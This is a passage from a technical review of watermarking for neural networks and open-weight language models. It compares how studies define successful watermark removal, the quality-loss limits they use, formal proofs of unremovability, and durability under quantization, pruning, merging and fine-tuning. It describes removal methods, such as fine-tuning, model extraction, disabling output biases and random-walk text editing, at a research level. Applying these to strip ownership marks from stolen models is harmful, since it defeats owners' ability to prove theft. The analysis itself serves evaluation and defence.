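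The older attacks also do better under the looser limit. The researchers ran five of them against the same ten schemes with the same labelled pictures. Of the 50 combinations, five succeed under the 90% limit and one under the five-point limit. The new attack is far ahead under either limit, but the stronger claim that it defeats all ten schemes depends on which limit is used.

That claim is also weaker on other data, for a different reason. The paper describes the results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) as similar, but with labelled pictures, removal meets its criterion for only six schemes on MNIST and three on CIFAR-100. All nine removals lowered accuracy by less than three points, so they would also pass the five-point limit. In the other cases, the match stayed above the decision threshold, sometimes barely. The Noise network on CIFAR-100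 still gave the assigned label for about two of its 100 trigger pictures, against a threshold of 1.5%. The network marked with the scheme of Adi and colleagues did so for about 22, against a threshold of 1.8%, and also lost 10.8 points of accuracy.

The researchers' data partly support their reason for a looser limit. For Frontier Stitching on CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss shrank from 4.9 points with 2% of the training set to 2.6 points with 5% and 1.8 points with 10%. Whether an attack meets a strict limit therefore depends partly on how many pictures the thief has. With a third of the training set, the loss was only 0.2 points, but the watermark match rose back above the threshold, so that attack fails under any limit.

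The combination of transfer learning and label smoothing that removed every watermark for Lukas and colleagues did much worse in *Neural Dehydration*, which tested it on three schemes with a third of the training images. The resulting networks scored only about 79%, a loss of at least 14 points, so they fail both limits.

Owners can also give up accuracy to protect a mark. Adding 200 decoy pictures to the trigger set of Adi and colleagues misled the attack, and the mark survived almost intact. But the decoys lowered the marked network's accuracy from 93.9% to 89.4%. The owner would have to accept that 4.5-point loss on every copy, including the legitimate ones, to stop an attack that would otherwise lower the accuracy of the thief's copy by 7.9 points.

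### Erased marks that count as robust

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* requires "comparable" accuracy, but when scoring their experiments, the researchers disregarded any derived model whose test accuracy fell by more than 5%. They probably mean five percentage points, the same limit Lukas and colleagues use, because they report other drops as differences between two percentages.

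They watermarked 55 networks, using eleven schemes on each of five datasets, and tried nine attacks on each network, for 99 attempts per dataset. On the three easier datasets, 72 attempts succeeded for MNIST, 67 for a collection of traffic signs and 55 for CIFAR-10. Only 19 succeeded for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and 14 for CIFAR-100. The researchers attributed the difference to accuracy, which the attacks tended to lower by more than 5% on the two harder datasets.

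The limit strongly affects the results for model extraction. The source models scored between 57% and 79% on the two harder datasets. After the basic version of the attack, none of the 22 derived models gave the assigned label for more than 65% of the trigger pictures, below the 80% the study requires to prove ownership. By that standard the attack removed all 22 watermarks, but the study counts at least 18 of the attacks as failures because the derived models had become too inaccurate.

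A 90% limit might not change many of these results, because it would allow losses of 5.7 to 7.9 points on these networks and the researchers describe the actual drop as huge. But the low success rates on the harder datasets are still weak evidence of whether the marks themselves are hard to erase. All nine attacks succeeded against the scheme of Adi and colleagues on MNIST, and none succeeded on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The paper concludes that every scheme is broken, which is right for the easier datasets, but it has no successful attack against this scheme or two others on either of the harder ones.

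The decision threshold, the match rate required to prove ownership, can matter as much as the loss limit. With the loss limit fixed at 5%, ordinary fine-tuning removed 19 of the 55 watermarks at a 10% threshold and 36 at an 80% threshold. Two studies with the same loss limit but different thresholds can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

### Useful and useless without a number

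*DAWN* sets no numerical limit, but its discussion of removal implies a very loose one. The first copy a thief trains on the scheme's answers carries the mark, and the researchers tested whether copying that copy would remove it. The match fell below 20% in all six cases, short of the 50% they required to prove ownership.

| Network | Original | Marked copy | After removal | Loss from original | Loss from marked copy |
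|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 98.7% | 71.1% | 49.1% | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Traffic signs, small | 91.5% | 50.7% | 29.5% | 62.0 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 84.5% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 46.7 | 7.9 |
| Traffic signs, large | 98.4% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 94.7% | 88.4% | 84.9% | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Caltech-256, large | 74.6% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The researchers dismiss the three small networks as "too inaccurate to be useful" and accept that the three large ones remained useful. They conclude that the scheme protects against a thief with little data, but not one with unlimited access to pictures. Any limit between ten and 46 points would sort these six networks the same way.

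The large CIFAR-10 network would fail the five-point limit, which would move it to the other group. It would also narrowly fail the 90% limit, which requires 85.2% accuracy. It would pass both if the loss were counted from the marked copy, because removing the mark lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points and the rest of the loss came from making that copy. Similarly, more than half of the small networks' accuracy loss occurred before the thief tried to remove the mark. Their poor accuracy is good evidence that copying with little data works badly, but much weaker evidence that the mark is hard to remove.

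The same distinction explains the "additional degradation" of 20–60% that the paper reports for removal by fine-tuning. These percentages are increases in the accuracy gap between the copy and the original, not drops in accuracy. The large CIFAR-10 copy was 6.3 points less accurate than the original before fine-tuning and 9.7 points less accurate afterward. This additional loss of 3.5 points is a 56% increase in the gap.

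Because the paper's standard has no numerical threshold, it also shifts between experiments. One small traffic-sign network, trained with a technique that discourages memorising, ended with a match of 25% and an accuracy of 79%, almost 13 points below the 91.7% from ordinary training. The researchers still include it among the networks that kept a high accuracy.

They also report that pruning removes the mark only by making the network useless, but one of their results contradicts this. With half its weights set to zero, the large traffic-sign copy still scored 97.4%, down from 97.7%, while the match fell to 33%. At the 50% threshold, that counts as successful removal under almost any limit on lost accuracy. The owner could reasonably lower the threshold, because with 43 classes an unrelated network would rarely give the assigned label by chance. But that defence would depend on changing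 the test, not on lost accuracy.

### Strict or lenient

Papers have not consistently become more explicit about the limit. Numerical limits have been available since 2021, and *ChainMarks* adopted the 90% limit in 2025, but *DeepTracer* required only accuracy "within an acceptable range" that same year. Under that wording, its defenders could either accept or reject the 86.0% network from *Neural Dehydration*.

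The best argument for a strict limit on CIFAR-10 is again that a small network can roughly match the accuracy that a lax limit accepts. Under the 90% limit, a network that scores 94.2% can fall to 84.8%, and the small nine-layer CIFAR-10 network in *DAWN* reached 84.6% with ordinary training.

That argument assumes the thief has enough data to train the small network. In *Neural Dehydration*, thieves who had 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a new network on the stolen one's answers reached at most 49% accuracy. For such a thief, a stolen network that scores 86% is a large gain, even though it fails the five-point limit. Under a strict limit, the watermark would count as robust while the thief was running a much better service than they could have built.

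Researchers should choose the limit that makes their own claim harder to establish, which means a strict limit for an attack and a lenient one for a watermark. By that standard, the 90% limit suits *ChainMarks*, a watermark, better than *Neural Dehydration*, an attack. Removing eight watermarks out of ten with at most five points of accuracy lost, using 2% of the training data, would have been a more convincing headline result than removing all ten with up to a tenth of the accuracy lost. Readers can make this comparison only because *Neural Dehydration* reports the accuracy and the match for every scheme, which is more useful than any single limit.

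## A formal definition of removal for language model weights

In the classifier studies, researchers set a limit on how much quality a model could lose and counted the removals that stayed within it. A proof that a mark is unremovable has to include such a limit in its claim. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn, Tal Malkin and Mariana Raykova, does this for open-weight language models. Its guarantee depends on how the paper measures lost quality and on its assumption that the thief knows little.

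### The removability game

Cryptographers often define security through an imaginary game between an attacker and a referee. The removability game has four steps:

1. The referee draws a secret key at random.
2. The referee picks an original model and uses the key to mark it.
3. The thief receives the marked model, but not the key or the original, and hands back a derived model.
4. The thief wins if the owner's test no longer finds the mark and the derived model's quality loss is within a stated bound.

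If $x$ is the original's list of $n$ weights and $x'$ is the thief's, the thief wins when

$$\text{Detect}(x') = \text{false} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{loss}(x, x') \le \ell(n).$$

The bound $\ell(n)$ limits the loss and can grow with the number of weights. A mark is unremovable if every thief with feasible computing power has a negligible chance of winning, which means the chance shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem's size. A claim that a mark is unremovable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss function and the bound. The game measures loss relative to the unmarked original, not the marked model.

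*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) sets the limit at zero. Wurm asks whether there is a network, no larger than a given size, that agrees with the marked one on every ordinary input but gets at least one trigger input wrong. The usefulness condition is as strict as possible, but the removal condition is lax, since real ownership tests tolerate some wrong answers.

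Wurm's definition also leaves out what the thief knows. It describes the ordinary inputs by a set of linear inequalities, and each trigger input violates at least one of them. In a ReLU network, whose units output zero when their weighted sum is negative, one extra unit per hidden layer can detect that violation and change the answer to the trigger without affecting any ordinary input. If the size limit leaves room for those units, every such mark counts as removable, even though a thief who doesn't know the triggers couldn't place the units. Wurm considers it more realistic that a thief would slightly perturb the existing weights.

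### Noise in the output biases

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in its vocabulary, the last layer computes a score, which is a weighted sum plus a constant called the bias. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

Christ and colleagues watermark the model by adding a random number to each token's bias. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and the list of them, $\Delta$, is the secret key. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding a number one standard deviation above zero multiplies a token's probability, relative to that of a token whose number is zero, by about 1.65.

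To test a suspect model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the corresponding number in the key, and adds up the products. For an untouched copy, the sum is close to $\varepsilon^2 n$, where $n$ is now the size of the vocabulary. The owner declares the mark present if the sum is at least $\tau\varepsilon^2 n$, where $\tau$ is the fraction of the full match required. The paper gives no value for $\tau$, so the calculations below use $\tau = 1/2$.

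Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the key is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6). An untouched copy has a match of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.71. A thief who guesses and adds (0.4, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1) changes the match by 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.02 − 0.06 = 0, so the mark is as strong as before. A thief who knew the key could bring the match to zero by subtracting the key.

The owner can also test text alone by adding up the secret numbers of the distinct tokens in a passage. In unrelated text, the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel, while text from the marked model contains more tokens with positive numbers. If the model has many plausible tokens to choose from at each step, the secret numbers average about $\varepsilon^2$ per distinct token, and the sum for a passage with $k$ distinct tokens is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations above chance. For 100 distinct tokens, that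 is three standard deviations at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and five at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

### How far a thief has to move

The paper's first theorem concerns the weight test. It measures quality loss by the Euclidean distance between the thief's biases and the original ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The theorem gives the mark as unremovable for the bound

$$\ell(n) = \frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

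provided that the thief's uncertainty about the original has a particular form. Having seen the marked biases, the thief must consider the original equally likely to lie in any direction from them, at the distance that the noise would produce.

Geometrically, the marked and original models are two points in a space with one dimension per token. A flat boundary between them, perpendicular to the line joining them, separates the models that pass the owner's test from those that don't. The shortest way across the boundary is straight towards the original, but the thief doesn't know that direction. With tens of thousands of dimensions, almost any guess is nearly perpendicular to the correct direction, so even a large change to the model brings it hardly any closer to the boundary.

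The proof makes this precise. If the thief adds a change $u$ to the marked biases, the new match is

$$(\Delta + u)\cdot\Delta = \|\Delta\|^2 + u\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is about $\varepsilon^2 n$, whatever the thief does. To the thief, the second term is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|u\|$, so it is as likely to strengthen the mark as to weaken it. More computing power doesn't help, because the marked model contains no further information about the direction.

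For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the owner's noise has a length of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, or 224ε. The theorem's bound is 12,655ε with base-2 logarithms, about 57 times that length. The paper has a separate symbol for the natural logarithm, so its "log" is presumably base 2. With natural logarithms, the bound would be 68 times as long as the noise.

These figures show how the bound scales, but they do not guarantee anything about a real model, because the theorem ignores constant factors and describes what happens as the vocabulary grows. The equation above gives a more direct estimate. Halving the match requires the second term to be $-0.5\,\varepsilon^2 n$ or lower.

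| Length of the thief's change | Multiple of the owner's noise | Luck needed, in standard deviations | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224ε | 1 | 112 | practically zero |
| 1,118ε | 5 | 22 | practically zero |
| 5,000ε | 22 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 12,655ε | 57 | 2 | 1 in 41 |
| 25,000ε | 112 | 1 | 1 in 6 |

At the theorem's bound, a thief would succeed about once in 41 attempts, which is too often to call negligible. The proof covers only changes that grow more slowly than the bound. A limit of 5,000ε would give much better protection at this vocabulary size and still be 22 times the length of the owner's noise.

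The same arithmetic applies to false accusations. An innocent model whose biases lie 25,000ε from the original's has a one-in-six chance of reaching half the full match. The owner's test therefore also requires the suspect's biases to be fairly close to the marked ones. The paper gives the maximum distance as $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 n$ in the algorithm and $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon n$ in the proof that false accusations are negligible. That proof also takes the squared length of the owner's noise to be about $\varepsilon^2 n^2$, although the bound it cites gives $\varepsilon^2 n$. The larger distance is 25,000ε here, so the innocent model in this example would still meet this requirement. Innocent developers are much better protected if their models' biases are close to the original's, since at 5,000ε a false match is as unlikely as the removal in the table.

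### Distance as a measure of usefulness

A change of 12,655ε, spread evenly over 50,000 biases, moves each one by about 57ε. If ε is 0.5, a typical token becomes more than a trillion times more or less likely relative to the others. A model with random changes that large would be useless, so the bound is extremely lenient, which suits a claim that a watermark is robust.

But distance can overstate or understate the damage to a model. Adding 100 to every bias doesn't change the model's output, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Yet it moves the biases by 22,361, so with ε at 0.5 the game would count the model as ruined. Adding 100 to a single bias moves the model by only 100, which is less than the owner's noise, but the model would then produce the same token over and over.

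The first problem is easy to fix, since the owner can subtract the average bias from each model before comparing them. For the text test, Christ and colleagues similarly assume that a thief has no reason to shift all the scores when a smaller change would have the same effect. The second problem is harder because it requires a loss function that reflects how the model behaves. *GaussMark* (2025), which adds similar noise to other weights in a language model, cites evidence that small changes to the weights need not degrade the model's output. This gives distance some empirical support for small random changes, but doesn't make it a reliable guide for larger or deliberately chosen ones.

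### What the thief knows about the original

The theorem needs the thief to be uncertain about the original, where *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) instead limits the thief's computing power. Even partial knowledge of the original biases weakens the guarantee. Suppose the thief can estimate each one without looking at the marked model, with an error whose standard deviation is $s$. Combining that estimate with the marked value in the statistically best way leaves a match of about

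$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

of the full match. If $s$ equals ε, half the match remains. If $s$ is half of ε, only a fifth remains. The resulting biases are also closer to the original than those of the marked model, so by the game's own measure the thief ends up with a better model than the one the owner released. Stronger noise makes the mark easier to detect, but it also makes any outside knowledge more valuable to the thief.

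In practice, the thief may know the original biases exactly. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open-weight architecture has biases in its output layer. An owner would have to add them to carry the mark, and a thief could disable them. In the game, the original biases are all zero and everyone knows it, so $s$ is zero. The thief recovers the original exactly, with no quality loss, and wins under any limit.

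This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption about the thief's uncertainty fails in this case. But it leaves the theorem with little practical use for current models, whatever loss limit is chosen. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the mark is not durable on current architectures, though they still include it in their tests of ordinary modifications.

*GaussMark* avoids this objection by adding its noise to existing weights that a thief can't delete without damaging the model. Its theoretical guarantees cover how well the owner can detect the mark, not whether a thief can remove it. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) proposes another unremovable mark, for an adversary with access to most of the model. That condition would matter for a fully open-weight release, where the thief has access to everything.

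The guarantee for the text test is also limited to a thief who changes only the output biases. It therefore does not cover fine-tuning, which usually changes other layers. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief who could succeed by changing other weights could also learn how to change just the biases, but leave a formal treatment to future work.

### Results on OPT-6.7B

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two versions of OPT, an open-weight language model, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The models wrote stories, essays and code in passages of up to 300 tokens. Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored each passage's quality out of 100. Unmarked text averaged about 60.

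On the smaller model, the text test found the mark in at least 80% of passages when ε was 0.5 or more. On the larger one, the researchers simulated a removal attack by adding fresh random noise to the marked biases:

- With noise as strong as the owner's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6.
- With noise twice as strong, quality fell to zero at ε = 1, where the test still found the mark at least half the time.
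- With noise five times as strong, quality was close to zero for ε of at least 0.6, and detection largely failed.

The main result is that the strongest attack had to reduce quality to zero to bring detection down to 50%, so it fails under any sensible limit on quality loss. But this result doesn't show how often the test finds the mark at losses a thief might accept. For example, if the attacked model had to keep at least 90% of its original score, we would need to know the detection rate for models that score 54 or more.

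Random noise is also a weak attack. It is the blind guess the theorem describes, so the experiment mostly confirms that blind guessing works badly. Gloaguen and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic. A thief would more plausibly choose changes that preserve the model's quality, or use what they know about the original biases.

Even the strongest noise probably didn't erase the mark from the weights. Noise five times as strong as the owner's corresponds to the second row of the table above, where halving the match would take a coincidence of 22 standard deviations. The text test failed instead because the damaged model kept repeating itself, which left few distinct tokens in each passage for the owner to add up. The researchers acknowledge this and say that most passages under the strongest attack had fewer than 20 distinct tokens. They also say that their plots include only passages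 with at least 20, so it's unclear how the reported detection rates treat the most badly damaged text.

They add that the theory's strong trade-off weakens at realistic sizes. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the proof gives a meaningful guarantee against missed detections only if a passage has at least about 125 distinct tokens, but the vast majority of their passages had fewer than 100. They present the experiments as a demonstration of feasibility.

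### An impossibility result for generated text

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They study marks on generated text and images, and prove that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any such mark without reducing quality. The attacker starts with a marked response to a prompt and wants an unmarked one that is at least as good. The new response doesn't have to mean the same thing, so for an essay prompt, any essay that would earn the same grade will do.

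The attack needs a quality checker that scores any response to the prompt, and an editing tool that makes small random changes, such as replacing a few words. Each change has a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker takes a random walk through the set of good responses by editing the response repeatedly and keeping only the edits that pass the checker.

If the walk can reach every good response and goes on long enough, its endpoint no longer depends on where it started. The endpoint doesn't depend on the secret key either, because the attacker's tools have no connection to the key. The owner's test then flags the final text no more often than it flags unrelated text. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the theorem gives the attacker about a 45% chance of success. The chance is that low because the basic theorem assumes that the walk works only from responses of at least median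 quality. Extending that assumption to lower-quality responses raises it to nearly 90%.

The formal definition allows no quality loss, although Zhang and colleagues note that one could add a tolerance $\gamma$ and accept any response that scores at most $\gamma$ lower than the original. Their experiments were less strict. They removed three kinds of watermark from text by Llama 2, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and asked GPT-4 to compare the text before and after. A strong preference counted as plus or minus one and everything else as zero, so a slight preference for the original didn't count as a loss. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, which rules out frequent severe damage, but slight damage could still have been common.

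The attack needs the quality checker because the smaller model that made the edits wrote much worse text on its own. GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking quality should be no harder than producing it, so a model that can write a good response should be able to recognise one.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. Their best checker, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4% for agreement with human judgements, and it was too expensive to use in the attack. They also found that a language model could always identify which of two starting texts an edited text came from, even after hundreds of edits. The walk's output therefore still carried traces of its starting point, though a text can lose its watermark and keep such traces.

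The attacks removed the mark in 26.1% of cases on average, but only 10.5% of cases counted as successes after human reviewers compared the edited texts with the originals. Requiring a useful result eliminated about 60% of the apparent removals. The reviewers' rule was strict because any preference for the original counted as degradation, and reviewers will sometimes prefer the original even when the two texts are equally good. The sample was also small, with ten volunteers reviewing at most 20 texts for each combination of mark and attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better checkers could make the attacks more effective, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

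### Why the result doesn't settle ownership marks

Zhang and colleagues treat watermarks that protect ownership of the weights as a separate problem. Their attacker removes the watermark from one response at a time without changing the model, so an owner who can inspect the weights would still find the mark there.

The result is more relevant when the owner can examine only the model's text. A thief who edited every reply could defeat a text test without touching the weights, but the editing would delay each reply. One tool that Harel-Canada and colleagues used to paraphrase whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take almost six hours. Few customers would wait that long for a reply, although faster editing tools could shorten the delay.

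An attacker could try to apply the same argument to weights by making small random changes to the model and keeping those that preserve its quality. The two papers' assumptions would then conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker an exact quality checker, while Christ and colleagues define quality by distance from an original that the attacker can't locate. An attacker who could measure that distance exactly could change one bias at a time and work out its original value from how the distance changed. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take 50,001 measurements and remove all the uncertainty the theorem relies on.

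This wouldn't work as described, because no benchmark measures distance from the original weights and real scores are noisy. But a thief can usually measure how well a stolen model performs, and each measurement may reveal something about the original. In the removability game, the thief receives only the marked model, and the theorem's assumption about the thief's uncertainty doesn't account for what such measurements might reveal.

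## Watermarks in open-weight language models after ordinary modification

The thief in the removability game tries to erase a mark, but ordinary changes to an open-weight model can also weaken one. Most people who alter such a model want it to run on cheaper hardware or do better at a particular job. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if it survives these changes. They cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as evidence of how often people share edited versions. A thief who adapts a stolen model for a product would make the same changes and might lose the mark without knowing it was there.

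### Reading the mark from text

An owner who can't inspect a suspect model's weights may still be able to test its text. In a scheme called KGW, a secret key and the preceding token select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green". The software that generates the text then raises the scores of those tokens. In 200 tokens of unrelated text, about 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about six. If the owner flags every passage with at least 65 green tokens, about 1% of unrelated passages will be false alarms.

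Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that generates its text and can leave out the step that raises token scores, so the owner has to train the preference into the weights. The owner can do this by distillation, training a copy of the model to imitate the token probabilities of the version with raised scores. The same count then detects the watermark in the copy's text.

GaussMark adds secret noise to existing weights and requires a different test. The owner can calculate which small change to the original weights would make a given passage more probable. If the passage came from the marked model, this change tends to point in the same direction as the noise, whereas for unrelated text it is just as likely to point the other way.

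Quantization and pruning are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so they tend to preserve its watermark too. Fine-tuning on ordinary text tends to weaken the watermark because it trains the model to imitate text with no excess of green tokens. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so including an unmarked model dilutes the watermark.

### Durability tests on Llama 2

Gloaguen and colleagues tested watermarks in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each modified model, they generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from the openings of news-style articles and set the test to a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of passages flagged for some of their settings. Perplexities are in brackets and measure how hard the text is for another language model to predict (lower is better).

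| Change to the marked model | KGW, distilled | KTH, distilled | Noise in output biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (6.6) | 81% (9.7) | 98% (7.5) | 99% (7.5) |
| Four-bit quantization | 98% (6.6) | 77% (7.4) | 99% (8.6) | 97% (8.0) |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% (8.4) | 79% (7.8) | not tested | 97% (10.5) |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% (7.7) | 15% (6.9) | 93% (7.5) | 68% (12.0) |
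| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 22% (5.5) | 10% (5.7) | 23% (7.0) | 29% (7.1) |
| 2,500 steps of training on mathematics | 55% (4.6) | 12% (4.5) | 51% (5.9) | 66% (5.8) |

KTH is another scheme designed for use during text generation. The third scheme, by Christ and colleagues, adds a bias layer that a thief could simply disable.

Every mark largely survived quantization and pruning, but none survived full fine-tuning on web text. The first 500 steps, about eight million tokens, cut detection of the distilled KGW mark to 35%. None of the marks was durable under fine-tuning on mathematics either, when the researchers tested answers to mathematics questions. The table shows less damage from this training only because its test passages are news-style text. The mathematics answers are the more relevant test, because a thief who fine-tunes a model for mathematics will mostly use it for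 mathematics.

Owners can make a distilled mark more durable by distilling for longer. On the much smaller GPT-2, the researchers increased the distillation data from about 40 million tokens to nine billion. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, detection was 91% with the longer distillation and 66% with the shorter one. After the same amount of training on web text, the figures were 84% and 73%. Further experiments showed that the benefit levels off.

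### Why the pruning tests stop at half the weights

Gloaguen and colleagues did not measure detection in models with more than half their weights pruned, because they judged the quality "too low to be usable". They give no quality score for these models and no threshold for usability. They also stopped at four bits for quantization because going lower significantly degraded the text. Both decisions applied a usefulness requirement before testing for the watermark, whereas the studies of classifiers tested for it first and then discounted attacks that did too much damage.

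The reported perplexities don't indicate what perplexity limit was used to exclude heavily pruned models. The results include several models with perplexities of 12 to 13, among them a GaussMark model whose perplexity rose from 7.5 to 12.0 after merging. If the excluded models had perplexities of, say, 15, the limit was fairly strict, given the models that were included. If their perplexities were in the hundreds, almost any limit would have excluded them.

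Leaving these models out favours the watermarks. If the marks disappear when 60% of the weights are removed, the study's results can't show it, so "durable against pruning" means durable up to 50%. A thief could also fine-tune a heavily pruned model to recover some of its quality, so a model that is useless immediately after pruning might still become useful. A cut-off that suits one seven-billion-parameter model may not suit larger ones. Reporting detection and quality at 60% and 70% would have been more informative and let readers reject the bad models themselves.

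### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is usually a measure of how well a model predicts human text. In these studies, a second model acts as a judge and predicts text written by the model under test. If the judge gives token $x_t$ the probability $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ after reading the tokens before it, a passage of $T$ tokens has perplexity

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

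If a judge gives every token in a text a probability of one in five, the text's perplexity is 5. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity, so perplexity is good for detecting a model that has stopped writing coherently.

Perplexity is bad at detecting errors in fluent text. Suppose a 200-token passage contains one wrong date, and the judge model assigns it a tenth of the probability of the right one. That multiplies the perplexity by $10^{1/200}$, raising it from 5.04 to 5.10. A model could get a fact wrong in every passage and the perplexity of its text would barely rise. A failed proof can also read as smoothly as a correct one, and continuing a news article requires little reasoning.

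Low perplexity can be a bad sign, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the Llama 2 tests, models with half their weights pruned had lower perplexity than models with a fifth pruned, for both distilled watermarks and all three pruning methods. With one method, perplexity for KGW was 8.4 with half the weights pruned and 10.0 with a fifth pruned. Removing more weights is unlikely to have made the model better. Under a strict perplexity limit, the more damaged model could therefore pass while the less damaged one fails.

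*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the problem because it reports both perplexity and benchmark scores for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table compares the effect of adding one of the paper's watermarks with the effect of then fine-tuning the marked model on French.

| Model | English perplexity | Score on broad exam questions |
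|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.81 | 68.8% |
| Marked | 5.69 | 67.6% |
| Marked, then fine-tuned on French | 5.71 | 54.4% |

Marking the model raised its perplexity by 49% and lowered its exam score by 1.2 points, but fine-tuning raised perplexity by only 0.4% and lowered the score by 13.2 points. A limit on perplexity would reject the marking and accept the fine-tuning, which is the wrong result for anyone who needs the model's general knowledge.

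Perplexities from different papers aren't comparable either. Two of the newer studies tested Llama 2 with a distilled KGW mark and used the same judge model. Detection rates were broadly similar, but perplexity was about 7 in one and about 13 in the other. A perplexity limit would have to be set relative to a reference model measured in exactly the same way.

### MarkTune and OpenStamp

Two newer schemes aim for a stronger mark with less damage to the text. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with a small amount of GaussMark noise and then train the model further, rewarding it for text that scores highly on the owner's test and penalizing it for drifting away from human writing. On Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 78.8% with GaussMark to 96.4%, and perplexity fell slightly. They then modified the marked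 model in three ways:

| Change to the marked model | Perplexity | Detection | Removed if below 80%? | Removed if below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.04 | 96.4% | no | no |
| Eight-bit quantization | 5.27 | 75.4% | yes | no |
| A fifth of the weights pruned | 5.49 | 83.8% | no | no |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 5.18 | 58.4% | yes | no |

Perplexity rose by less than 5% after quantization and less than 3% after merging, which could be chance, given how much perplexity varies between passages. But the share of passages that escaped detection rose from 3.6% to 24.6% after quantization and to 41.6% after merging. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining detection as "nontrivial" and say that the results support robustness. Gloaguen and colleagues mark detection rates below 80% in red, which would include both of these results, although their false-alarm rate of 5% makes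 high detection easier to achieve.

The drop after eight-bit quantization is surprising, because other watermarks hardly changed in the Llama 2 tests. Perhaps MarkTune's training spreads the signal over weight changes so small that rounding destroys some of them, but the experiments don't test this.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the final layer, which computes the token scores. The edit favours tokens from one of 254 secret green lists, or a blend of several, depending on the meaning of the preceding text. The owner tests a passage by comparing its probability under the marked and original models, so the original weights must stay private. Detection on Llama 2 was 99.8% before quantization and 100% after.

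Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rates afterwards were:

| Scheme | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| KGW, distilled | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Noise in output biases | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |

As with mathematics, the watermark weakens most on the kind of text used in the new training. OpenStamp would appear undamaged if tested only on news-style text. Fine-tuning on web text instead weakened all the watermarks, though OpenStamp weakened most slowly.

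MarkTune and OpenStamp both acknowledge that perplexity doesn't reliably predict performance on other tasks, and both add three benchmarks. MarkTune's cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, while OpenStamp's cover science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. But both papers ran the benchmarks on watermarked models before any modification, so the scores measure only the quality lost to watermarking. For modified models, MarkTune reports only perplexity, and OpenStamp reports no quality score after instruction tuning or quantization. We therefore can't tell whether these modifications would count as successful removals if benchmark losses had to stay below a limit.

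The OpenStamp study applies a usefulness test to one deliberate attack, in which the thief replaces the marked final layer with random numbers and retrains it. The model's perplexity fell from over 78,000 after 80 million tokens of training to 352 after 800 million. The final figure is still above any reasonable limit, since the marked model's perplexity was 15. But given how far perplexity had fallen, the result mainly shows that the attack needs more than 800 million tokens.

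### When a mark is only partly gone

A detection rate can fall much faster than the watermark weakens. In the KGW example, suppose text from the marked model averages 75 green tokens per passage, 25 more than chance. A detection threshold of 65 green tokens would catch about 94% of passages. If fine-tuning reduces the average to 60, the same threshold would catch only about 24%, although 40% of the excess remains.

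The detection rate also depends on how much text the owner tests. Zhao and colleagues detected their watermark in 41.4% of 50-token passages, 73.6% of 100-token passages and 99.2% of 400-token passages from the same unmodified model. The 58.4% detection rate after merging therefore means little without the passage length, which was 200 tokens.

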